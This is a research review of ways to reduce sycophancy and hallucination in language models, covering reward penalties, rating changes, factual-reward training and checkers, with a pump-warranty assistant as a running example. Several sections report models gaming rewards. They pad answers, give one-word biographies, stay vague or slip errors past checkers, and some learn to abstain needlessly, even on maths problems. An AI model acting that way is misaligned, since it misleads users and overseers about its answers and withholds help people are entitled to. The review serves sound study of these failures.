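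The evidence is mixed on whether users will reward companies for making models more sycophantic. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about personal conflicts more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with about 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, against 77% for the other. People may like a chatbot to agree with them only up to a point.

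### Penalising agreement

The most direct fix is to subtract points during training whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked case, this is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the sycophancy rate at its original 30% for any optimisation strength. Lowering the rate requires a larger penalty. A 2-point penalty would make correction worth 1 point more than agreement and cut the rate to 14% at *k* = 1.

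Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and using the result to choose among several answers. Because the experiment selected finished answers, it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on the adjusted reward for thousands of steps. The model might learn to exploit a weakness in the measure, for example by implying agreement in ways the measure misses.

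The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong. Suppose a model agrees with true statements 90% of the time and the existing rewards favour neither answer. A 1-point penalty on all agreement would reduce that to 77% at *k* = 1, so the assistant would more often contradict customers who had read their warranty correctly. The pump company could avoid this by training on questions about its own manuals, where it knows which customer statements are true.

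### Changing the ratings

Developers can also change the data that produces the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a broader group of raters and checking how often they prefer answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. If this happens too often, the developer can give more weight to comparisons in which raters preferred a correction. The differences between the three datasets make this approach promising, but the researchers did not train models on the rebalanced ratings.

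Some direct evidence suggests that a better reward model would reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 answers per misconception and used a reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always took a truthful answer when one existed would have chosen a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time. Often, then, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

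The researchers narrowed this gap by changing the reward model's context. Before the conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then chose less sycophantic answers. The pump company could include such a request when it scores answers.

Another approach adds training examples instead of new ratings. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) generated examples in which a user's stated opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Models trained on them repeated users' opinions less often on new questions. For the pump assistant, similar examples would show customers asking the same warranty question but suggesting three years, five years or no answer, and would give the same correct reply each time.

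Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the model's grading instructions may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote instructions around values such as empathy and supportiveness, choosing 20 that were likely to favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points on average. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Grading instructions that favour a supportive tone should therefore also state that a supportive answer can correct the user.

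### Prompts and user profiles

A prompt can help without any training, but it is unlikely to be enough. When Omar and colleagues warned models about invented medical details, hallucinations fell by only about a third. *ELEPHANT* likewise reports that existing remedies had limited effect on social sycophancy, though it found steering more promising. Steering adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers, so it is rarely possible with commercial models.

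Removing unnecessary personal information from the context may reduce sycophancy more than adding another instruction. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested models with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles were linked to the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that agreement may have been appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, and found that placing a matching profile directly before the question raised it by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

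A warranty term doesn't depend on the customer's personality or opinions, so the pump company could leave the profile out when answering factual questions. It could also split the work into three requests. In the first, the language model would rewrite "since the warranty lasts five years, can I still claim?" as "how long is the warranty, and does this claim fall within it?" The rewrite must keep facts that affect the answer, such as the pump model and purchase date. In the second, the language model would answer the rewritten question without being given the customer's figure, and in the third it would use that answer to reply to the customer. This adds two requests, so the company should first test whether it reduces errors on false-premise questions without making answers worse for customers who were right.

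## Training with rewards for factual accuracy

A developer can avoid rewarding flattery by training with a factual reward, a score based on whether each answer is true rather than whether someone liked it. If the support assistant said the pump's warranty lasts five years when the manual gives three, the answer would score badly however pleasant it sounded. But the score is only as reliable as the method used to check the answer, and a model in training can find ways to score well without becoming more useful.

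### The training loop

Most recent methods repeat five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Software looks for evidence, on the web or in a stored collection. For short questions with a known answer, it can skip this step.
3. A checker, usually another language model, compares each answer with the evidence or the known answer.
4. A formula turns the checker's verdict into a reward.
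5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers gives the right warranty and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Most versions keep the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

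In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced factuality tuning, which trains a model on its own answers instead of the fixed set of answers that earlier methods used. It scores the answers with FActScore, so nobody has to rate them by hand. It then pairs more accurate answers with less accurate ones and trains the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

FLAME (2024) also changed the example answers used before that stage. Imitating text written by people can teach a model to state facts it never learned, so FLAME used the model's own answers as examples for factual requests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME with substitutes for parts that the original team had not released. They reproduced the gain in accuracy but not the original finding that FLAME preserved helpfulness. In a general test,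 FLAME's answers won 37.7% of comparisons against those of an ordinarily trained model, below the published figure of 51.2%.

With a fixed set of pairs, the model keeps learning from mistakes it may no longer make, and its new mistakes go uncorrected. Sampling fresh answers in each round avoids this but takes more computation.

### Partial credit or none

Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one false one. A proportional reward would be 0.9, and a binary reward, which is given only to answers without errors, would be 0. Removing the false claim would raise the proportional reward by only 0.1 but the binary reward by 1.

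The model can also raise a proportional reward without correcting any errors. If a response has nine true claims and one false one, adding ten easy, true claims raises its score from 0.9 to 0.95. Adding them doesn't raise a binary reward, because the false claim is still there.

A binary reward, however, discourages detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with twenty 36%. A reward proportional to the share of true claims would average 0.95 at any length. Each uncertain claim lowers the expected binary reward, so something else has to keep the model from saying as little as possible.

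### What the binary reward achieved

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with a binary reward. They took real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those that called for facts. To save time, they downloaded up to ten web pages for each request before training began. During training, software selected the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer for contradictions with them. The reward was 1 if the checker found none and 0 otherwise. Checking the whole answer at once made training two to four times faster than checking each claim separately.

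The researchers compared this reward with four alternatives. The first trained the model to imitate the most accurate of eight sampled answers, and the second used DPO on pairs of answers that differed in accuracy. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with a general quality rating from a language model as the reward and the other with a proportional reward based on VeriScore, which checks claims against retrieved documents.

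The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. For these questions, the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know". In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the overall quality of an answer. The last column averages ten tests of skills, including AlpacaEval, mathematics and programming.

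| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Skills average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Proportional reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

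Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate, which fits the evidence on approval ratings. The proportional reward did nearly as well as the binary reward on long answers, but the model trained with it scored 12.5 points lower on AlpacaEval, partly because it began making vague statements that were hard to get wrong. On Qwen3-4B, the binary reward cut the rate of false claims from 66.2% to 37.7% and the rate of wrong short answers from 68.7% to 41.9%.

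The 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. Almost all of the decrease was in false claims, which fell by about 16 per biography, while true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstention. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When the instructions required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same as before training. Training therefore hadn't changed the model's knowledge much, but had made it better at recognising which questions to decline.

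An abstention earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, so the model could have earned full marks by abstaining on everything. It kept answering because training also penalized it for drifting from the starting model, which works if the penalty is strong enough. In one comparison, a penalty strength of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented them. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the right setting seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when the score on any skills test fell by more than 10%, which limited the damage any of the rewards could do.

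A later attempt to reproduce the gains had mixed results. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models with both rewards and evaluated them with a score that combines the share and number of supported claims. The binary reward raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.1 but Qwen3-8B only from 65.6 to 65.8. The proportional reward gave 68.0 and 65.2, so neither reward was clearly better. The score's credit for detail can't fully explain Qwen3-8B's lack of improvement, because the score should have risen if the model had dropped false claims and kept true ones, as in the original study. Differences in training data or settings probably mattered.

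Luo and colleagues got larger gains by checking each step of the model's reasoning against web evidence and labelling it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learned to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers, which raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B to 71.8. It could still explore uncertain ideas while reasoning, without presenting them to the user as facts.

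### Scoring abstention separately

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, scored short answers 1 if right, 0 if the model abstained and −1 if wrong. They compared this with a binary reward that gives −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' reward is also binary, but it treats abstention as a success.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, both answers get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. If the other answer had been right, the abstention would have scored lower and become less likely.

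The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average shares of right and wrong answers. The models abstained on nearly all the remaining questions.

| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
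| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no retrieval | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 60% in every row. It lowered Qwen's accuracy without retrieval by about 4 points but raised Llama's accuracy with retrieval by almost 7. The retrieved documents evidently contained answers that Llama had not been using well. Llama's accuracy also rose from 83.0% to 84.6% on a school mathematics test that was not part of the training.

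The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. Like a penalty stated in a prompt, this reward sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If an abstention is given a reward of *a*, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the effect of changing this reward for Llama on CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
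|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the best net score. In this test, a reward of 0.5 would be better if an error did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good, as it would for the pump company.

### When the model abstains too much

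The three-way reward can fail early in training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that when a model knows few of the answers, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns the highest reward in those groups, so the model abstains more on every kind of question, including ones it could learn to answer. In one of their runs, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on 100% of questions, which made all the rewards equal and stopped learning.

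Their fix uses the group of answers to estimate whether the model can answer a question. If at least one answer in the group is right, an abstention gets a reward of −1, because the model could have answered correctly. If none is right, an abstention gets 1. Training starts on half the questions with a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't push the model toward either one. The second stage applies the new reward to every question.

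On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the repaired method raised Llama's right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. The ordinary three-way reward gave 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. Compared with the ordinary reward, the repaired method added 7.8 percentage points of right answers and 5.2 of wrong ones. For Llama, that trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

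The trade-off is less favourable for Qwen2.5 7B. With the repaired method, the model answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% with the ordinary reward. The repair is better for this model only if a wrong answer does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. Gao and colleagues report a large improvement on both models because their combined score also penalises frequent abstention.

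### Rewards for stated confidence

A model could also give its answer with a percentage and leave the decision about abstaining until later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, reports that training only on correctness often makes a model's confidence less reliable, and proposes a reward that covers both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64.

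To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer is right with probability *p*. The average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals its chance p of being right, and it is then p². With a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49, while one that claims certainty gets 0.40. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

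*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty for bad forecasts, which has no upper limit, could reward deliberate errors. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest model would average 0.5 points for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of about −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score as the penalty, the honest model would average 0.25, which is more than it would get from a deliberate error.

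Stated confidence would let the pump company use one model for several purposes. For example, the company could withhold warranty answers below 90% confidence but show suggestions for quieter running at 60%. This requires stable numbers, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model can give the same answer several times with different confidence each time. Its method ignores stated confidence and rewards agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, which should make agreement across repeated samples a better guide to accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence but takes it from the reasoning as well as the answer.

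### Empty and padded answers

A model can make its long answers more accurate by leaving out content the user asked for. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a checklist of required content for each question. The researchers trained two small models and recorded how many answers had no unsupported sentences and how well the answers covered the checklist, on a scale from 0 to 100.

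| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported / coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21% / 46 | 21% / 36 |
| Support only | 41% / 33 | 51% / 16 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 55 | 15% / 53 |
| Combined | 27% / 50 | 38% / 46 |

Rewarding only support increased the share of fully supported answers by a factor of about two or more, but reduced coverage, by more than half in the DeepSeek model. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved both measures in both models. It gives half its weight to full support, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's. An answer with an error can therefore still earn up to half the reward, so the model gains less accuracy than under the stricter version.

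This loss of coverage seems to conflict with the biography results, in which Qwen3-8B kept its true claims. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' reward also penalised sentences with no support in the evidence, while Chen and colleagues' penalised only contradictions. An answer can also keep the same number of true claims while dropping a point the user needed.

Other rewards encourage padding. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model with each of five methods, including FLAME, and gave each version the same tests. FactGRPO rewards supported claims with little regard for relevance, so adding true statements that did not address the request increased an answer's reward. Such statements appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the FactGRPO model. The model trained with FAITH, which had learned from short reference answers, often replied to a request for a biography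 with a single word. It had the highest share of supported claims in that test, although it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography.

None of the five clearly beat the untrained model overall. The training runs were smaller than the original ones, one of them a tenth as long, so the study is better evidence of loopholes in the rewards than of how well the methods can work. It did not include TruthRL or Chen and colleagues' binary reward. It recommends reporting relevance, the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside accuracy, which would have exposed the padding and the one-word biographies.

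*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, also warns that models can exploit a simple hallucination penalty in long answers. The model's developers vary the penalty's strength according to how well the answer does the medical task.

### When the checker is wrong

A model trained against a checker also learns the checker's mistakes. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) compared checkers on answers that people had labelled for unsupported text.

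| Checker | Share of hallucinated answers caught | Share of flagged answers that were really hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a checker | 72% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B as their checker, though with different instructions and evidence. In this test, more than four in ten of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Such false alarms deny reward to good answers. The specially trained checker raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the hallucinated answers, and reinforcement learning could make the kinds of hallucination it misses more common.

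Checkers can also treat a claim as false just because they find no evidence for it. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to avoid stating obscure facts. Penalising only claims that a document contradicts avoids this problem, but then a false claim goes unpenalised if no document mentions its subject.

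Using the same checker for training and testing can hide these faults. Yu and colleagues reward writing quality only if their checker finds no hallucination. With this reward, Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate on questions about supplied documents fell from 3.3% to 1.0%, while its creative-writing score rose from 17.0 to 27.5. But the same checker also measured the hallucination rate, so some of the fall may be due to the model learning to get errors past it. A different checker, or people grading a sample, would give a safer estimate. The pump company's answers should be easier to check because its manuals should answer most warranty questions.

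### Training only on answerable questions

Even a perfect checker can encourage guessing if every training question has an answer. Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for the right result and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores 0. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested how this training affects models' responses to questions that have no answer.

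Four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all abstained less often after training on about 40,000 competition problems. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. In another example, a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard no longer included the starting number. The model assumed there were 18 numbers and calculated an answer from that.

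To fix this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave the model 1 point for answering "I don't know" to them. The table shows how often each trained model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Word problems: ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions |
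|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The improvement carried over to factual questions, although all the added problems were mathematical. The smallest model barely improved on word problems, and abstained reliably only when about 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, but by up to 10 points on one small competition test. It fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. When half were, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

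The factual questions in this test were ones that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located. These are easier to recognise than questions about ordinary facts that the model doesn't know. The researchers did not test whether the trained models also abstained on factual questions they could have answered. The pump company's training set would need both questions that leave out the pump's model number and questions about terms that its manuals don't cover. It would also need enough answerable questions for the company to notice if the assistant began to abstain on those too.

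## Comparing and combining the three remedies

Each remedy works well against some causes of false answers and poorly against others. In the table, "feedback training" includes training on ratings and training with factual rewards.

| Cause | Prompting | Retrieval | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from memory | Can't supply the fact, but can get an abstention instead | Fixes it if the search finds the right passage | Adds little knowledge, but can teach abstention |
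| Guessing when unsure | Permission to abstain reduces it; "always answer" worsens it | Helps if a document has the answer; a near miss can prompt a guess | Ratings may worsen it; factual rewards that favour abstention over errors reduce it |
| Source misread | Checking each claim helps somewhat | Clearer passages help; too many can worsen it | Can teach better use of sources |
| False premise accepted | A warning reduces it; asking for short answers may worsen it | Helps if the passage contradicts the premise and the model follows the passage | Ratings may worsen it; penalising agreement with false claims should reduce it |
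| Source wrong or stale | "Use only the sources" worsens it | Correcting the collection fixes it; adding unreliable pages worsens it | Leaves it untouched, or worsens it by teaching the model to trust sources |

Training a model on correct answers to supply missing facts can make it answer wrongly more often. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reference answers to factual questions. Without retrieval, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. This is probably because many of the reference answers were facts the model didn't know, so it learned to answer whether or not it knew.

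Retrieval doesn't reliably correct a false premise because the premise also affects the search. If a customer writes "since the P200's warranty lasts five years", the search may favour a passage containing "five years", such as the warranty for the P300. The assistant then has a document that seems to confirm the customer's mistake.

### Tests on the same model and questions

The fairest way to compare remedies is to test them on the same model with the same questions, but few studies do this. Cherif's HalluScan mainly compares ways of detecting hallucinations. Rahmanian and colleagues compared two kinds of prompting on software diagrams, without retrieval or training.

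Wei and colleagues made a broader comparison when they tested TruthRL, their three-way factual reward. They tested each of two models with instructions alone, after RLHF, and after training with the factual reward. They ran every version with and without retrieved documents on the same four sets of questions. The table shows the average net score.

| Model | Instructions only | RLHF | Factual reward |
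|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | −20.9 | −37.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | −16.4 | −6.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no retrieval | −38.7 | −40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieval | −7.9 | −3.8 | 23.1 |

The factual reward with retrieval gave the best result for both models. RLHF helped modestly with retrieval but made results worse without it. Llama's RLHF version did improve slightly on CRAG, which supplied the training questions, but got worse on the other three sets, so testing it only on questions like those in training would have missed the decline.

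The comparison is weak evidence about prompting because every version received the same instructions, which let the model answer "I don't know" and told it to reject questions with a false premise. With these instructions alone, nearly half or more of the models' answers were still wrong. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current frontier model would probably follow the instructions better and gain less from training.

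*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compares prompting and preference training on a different kind of error: assistants that can use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, sometimes call one that doesn't exist. Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool in 34.8% of test cases where none was available. Reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before using tools raised its task score from 0.22 to 0.45, but also raised the rate of invented tools to 90.2%.

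They then tried two remedies on the trained model. An instruction never to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the rate only to 87.5%. DPO lowered it to 55.8%, using pairs in which the better answer stated that the tool was missing. Other pairs favoured using an available tool, to stop the model from becoming too cautious, but the task score still fell to 0.34. Both the score and the rate of invented tools remained higher than before the reasoning training.

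The instruction's failure is surprising because the model still followed instructions well in general. Its score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, had fallen only from 62.4 to 59.8. Inventing a tool differs somewhat from stating a false fact, but the result matters for assistants that run their own searches, since they might report results from a search they never made.

### Evidence from invented software packages

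Programming is a useful area for comparing the remedies because software can check the answers. Programmers build on packages, which are code that others have published in a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under such a name. Researchers count these errors by looking up each recommended name in the registry.

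*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) compares retrieval with self-checking for Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. For retrieval, the researchers indexed the 10,000 most downloaded crates and gave the model the five most relevant to each task, plus a list of functions built into the language. For self-checking, the model reviewed its own crate names and rewrote the answer up to three times. The table shows the share of crate names that the model invented.

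| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21.9% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| OpenCoder | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |

Self-checking did better on all three models, but neither remedy removed as much as a sixth of the errors. Most of the invented names were close to real ones, such as "httpresponse" for "http-response". Five crates relevant to the task may not include the one the model is about to misspell. Looking up each name in the registry would catch these mistakes, and the researchers recommend building this check into programming tools. The pump company could likewise look up each part number in its catalogue before the customer sees the answer.

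*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) compares self-checking with changes to the weights in three models. The researchers chose prompts that often led each model to invent Python packages, so about 85% of answers initially contained an invented name. Up to five rounds of checking and rewriting cut this to about 60%. Fine-tuning on examples with valid names, which trains the model by imitation rather than on ratings, cut it to about 24%.

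That comparison favours fine-tuning because the researchers tested the fine-tuned models on their training prompts. On new prompts, the average was about 46%. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-Coder, whose answers contained an invented package 5.8% of the time on training prompts and 48.1% of the time on new ones.

The paper's own method, BOUND, generalised better. It adjusts only a few parts of the model, aiming to make valid package names more likely and invented ones less likely without changing other predictions. On new prompts, it cut the share of answers with an invented package from about 86% to 31%, while the share with at least one real package rose slightly. The study did not measure whether the real packages were the right ones for the job.

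### Why percentages from separate studies can't be ranked

The remedy with the largest reported improvement is not necessarily the best, because the size of an improvement depends heavily on the test. Cherif found that the same four small models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of one set of questions, 74% of another and 93% of a third. A remedy that prevented two errors per 100 questions would remove 80% of the errors in the first set and about 2% in the third.

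The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 16.1% of the packages recommended by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B were invented, and retrieval lowered this to 12.2%. In the model-editing study, the rate for what appears to be the same model was above 40% before any remedy, because the researchers had kept only prompts that often caused the error. Any gap between the two studies' improvements would mostly reflect this difference in prompts.

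Even within one study, the hallucination rate depends on whether it is measured per answer or per package. On the new prompts, 83% of DeepSeek-Coder's answers contained at least one invented package, but only 44% of the packages it named were invented. The first figure is more useful to a programmer who will run the whole answer, and the second to one who will check each package separately.

Some reported gains are measured on different scales. A table in the survey by Lamba and colleagues lists retrieval with a 10-point rise in exact answers, adjusting a model's confidence with a fall in calibration error from 2.54 to 1.14, and RLHF with more answers that people prefer. These figures don't show which remedy prevents the most false answers.

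*Comparative Empirical Evaluation of Hallucination Mitigation Strategies in LLM-Based Text Generation* (Xu, Li and Zhao, 2026) compares four kinds of retrieval with three kinds of prompting, but takes all its results from earlier publications. It concludes that retrieval suits factual questions, while self-checking suits questions that depend on consistent logic. This is plausible and agrees with the causes in the first table. The finding that advanced retrieval adds 10 to 25 percentage points over basic versions is less useful for planning, because the original experiments may have differed in other ways besides the remedy.

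The size of the improvement also depends on the starting model. In the tests by Wei and colleagues on CRAG, the factual reward cut wrong answers by 23.6 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 8.9 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion, which made fewer errors to begin with. A developer using a still stronger model should expect a smaller gain in points, but would have to test the model to find out how much smaller.

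### Lost detail and unnecessary abstention

A remedy can lower the error rate by making the model say less. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini's answers to a set of programming questions contained 1,925 packages. A single prompt designed to prevent invented packages cut the total by 27%, to 1,398. The researchers then had the model confirm in a separate step that each package existed, and rewrite the code using only the confirmed ones. This reduced invented packages without losing many recommendations.

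The same problem can be much worse after training. In the model-editing study, the fine-tuned Llama model named no packages, real or invented, when asked for installation commands, so its hallucination rate alone would have looked perfect.

Unnecessary abstention can also spread to subjects the training didn't cover. R-Tuning, one of the alternatives that Wei and colleagues tested, trains a model on example answers that say "I don't know" whenever the question seems beyond its knowledge. After this training on factual questions, Llama abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The version trained with the factual reward abstained on 2.7%.

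Factual rewards can also fail this way if the checker is too strict. When simple rules replaced the model-based checker, only 3.6% of answers on CRAG were wrong, but almost none were right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which would have made abstaining the safest choice.

### Fluency and variety

Researchers measure fluency directly less often than accuracy. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people rate answers from four AI search engines. The answers scored about 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, although their citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Engines with more accurate citations tended to score slightly lower for fluency, perhaps because they copied more closely from web pages. Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced fluency only slightly, even in early 2023.

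*A Knowledge-Enhanced Platform (MetaSepsisKnowHub) for Retrieval Augmented Generation–Based Sepsis Heterogeneity* reports that retrieval made four models' answers about sepsis more accurate, but suggests that it also made complex answers less coherent. The evidence for this is a fall in two scores, context recall and context relevance. It is weak evidence because these scores normally measure the retrieved passages rather than the writing.

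For training, the closest recent evidence concerns overall quality. Chen and colleagues' binary factual reward hardly affected Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score, while their proportional reward lowered it substantially. Yu and colleagues' model improved at creative writing when its reward also covered writing quality. Neither test separates fluency from other qualities, but together they suggest that training for accuracy lowers quality only when the reward is badly designed.

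Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar requests but made their answers considerably less varied than training on example dialogues did. Less variety hardly matters in a support assistant, because every customer with the same pump should get the same warranty term, but it would matter more in a tool for writing advertisements.

### Delay, price and ease of updating

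The remedies also differ in when the developer pays for them. Training is expensive before release but usually adds no cost per answer, while retrieval and checking add to the cost of every answer.

| | Prompting | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write and test the wording | Clean and index the documents | Collect examples and run the training |
| For each answer | Almost nothing for an instruction; several requests for a check | A search and often thousands of extra tokens | Usually nothing |
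| When a fact changes | Edit the prompt, which is practical for only a few facts | Replace the document | Train again |
| When the developer changes models | Test the wording again | Keep the documents and test again | Repeat the training |

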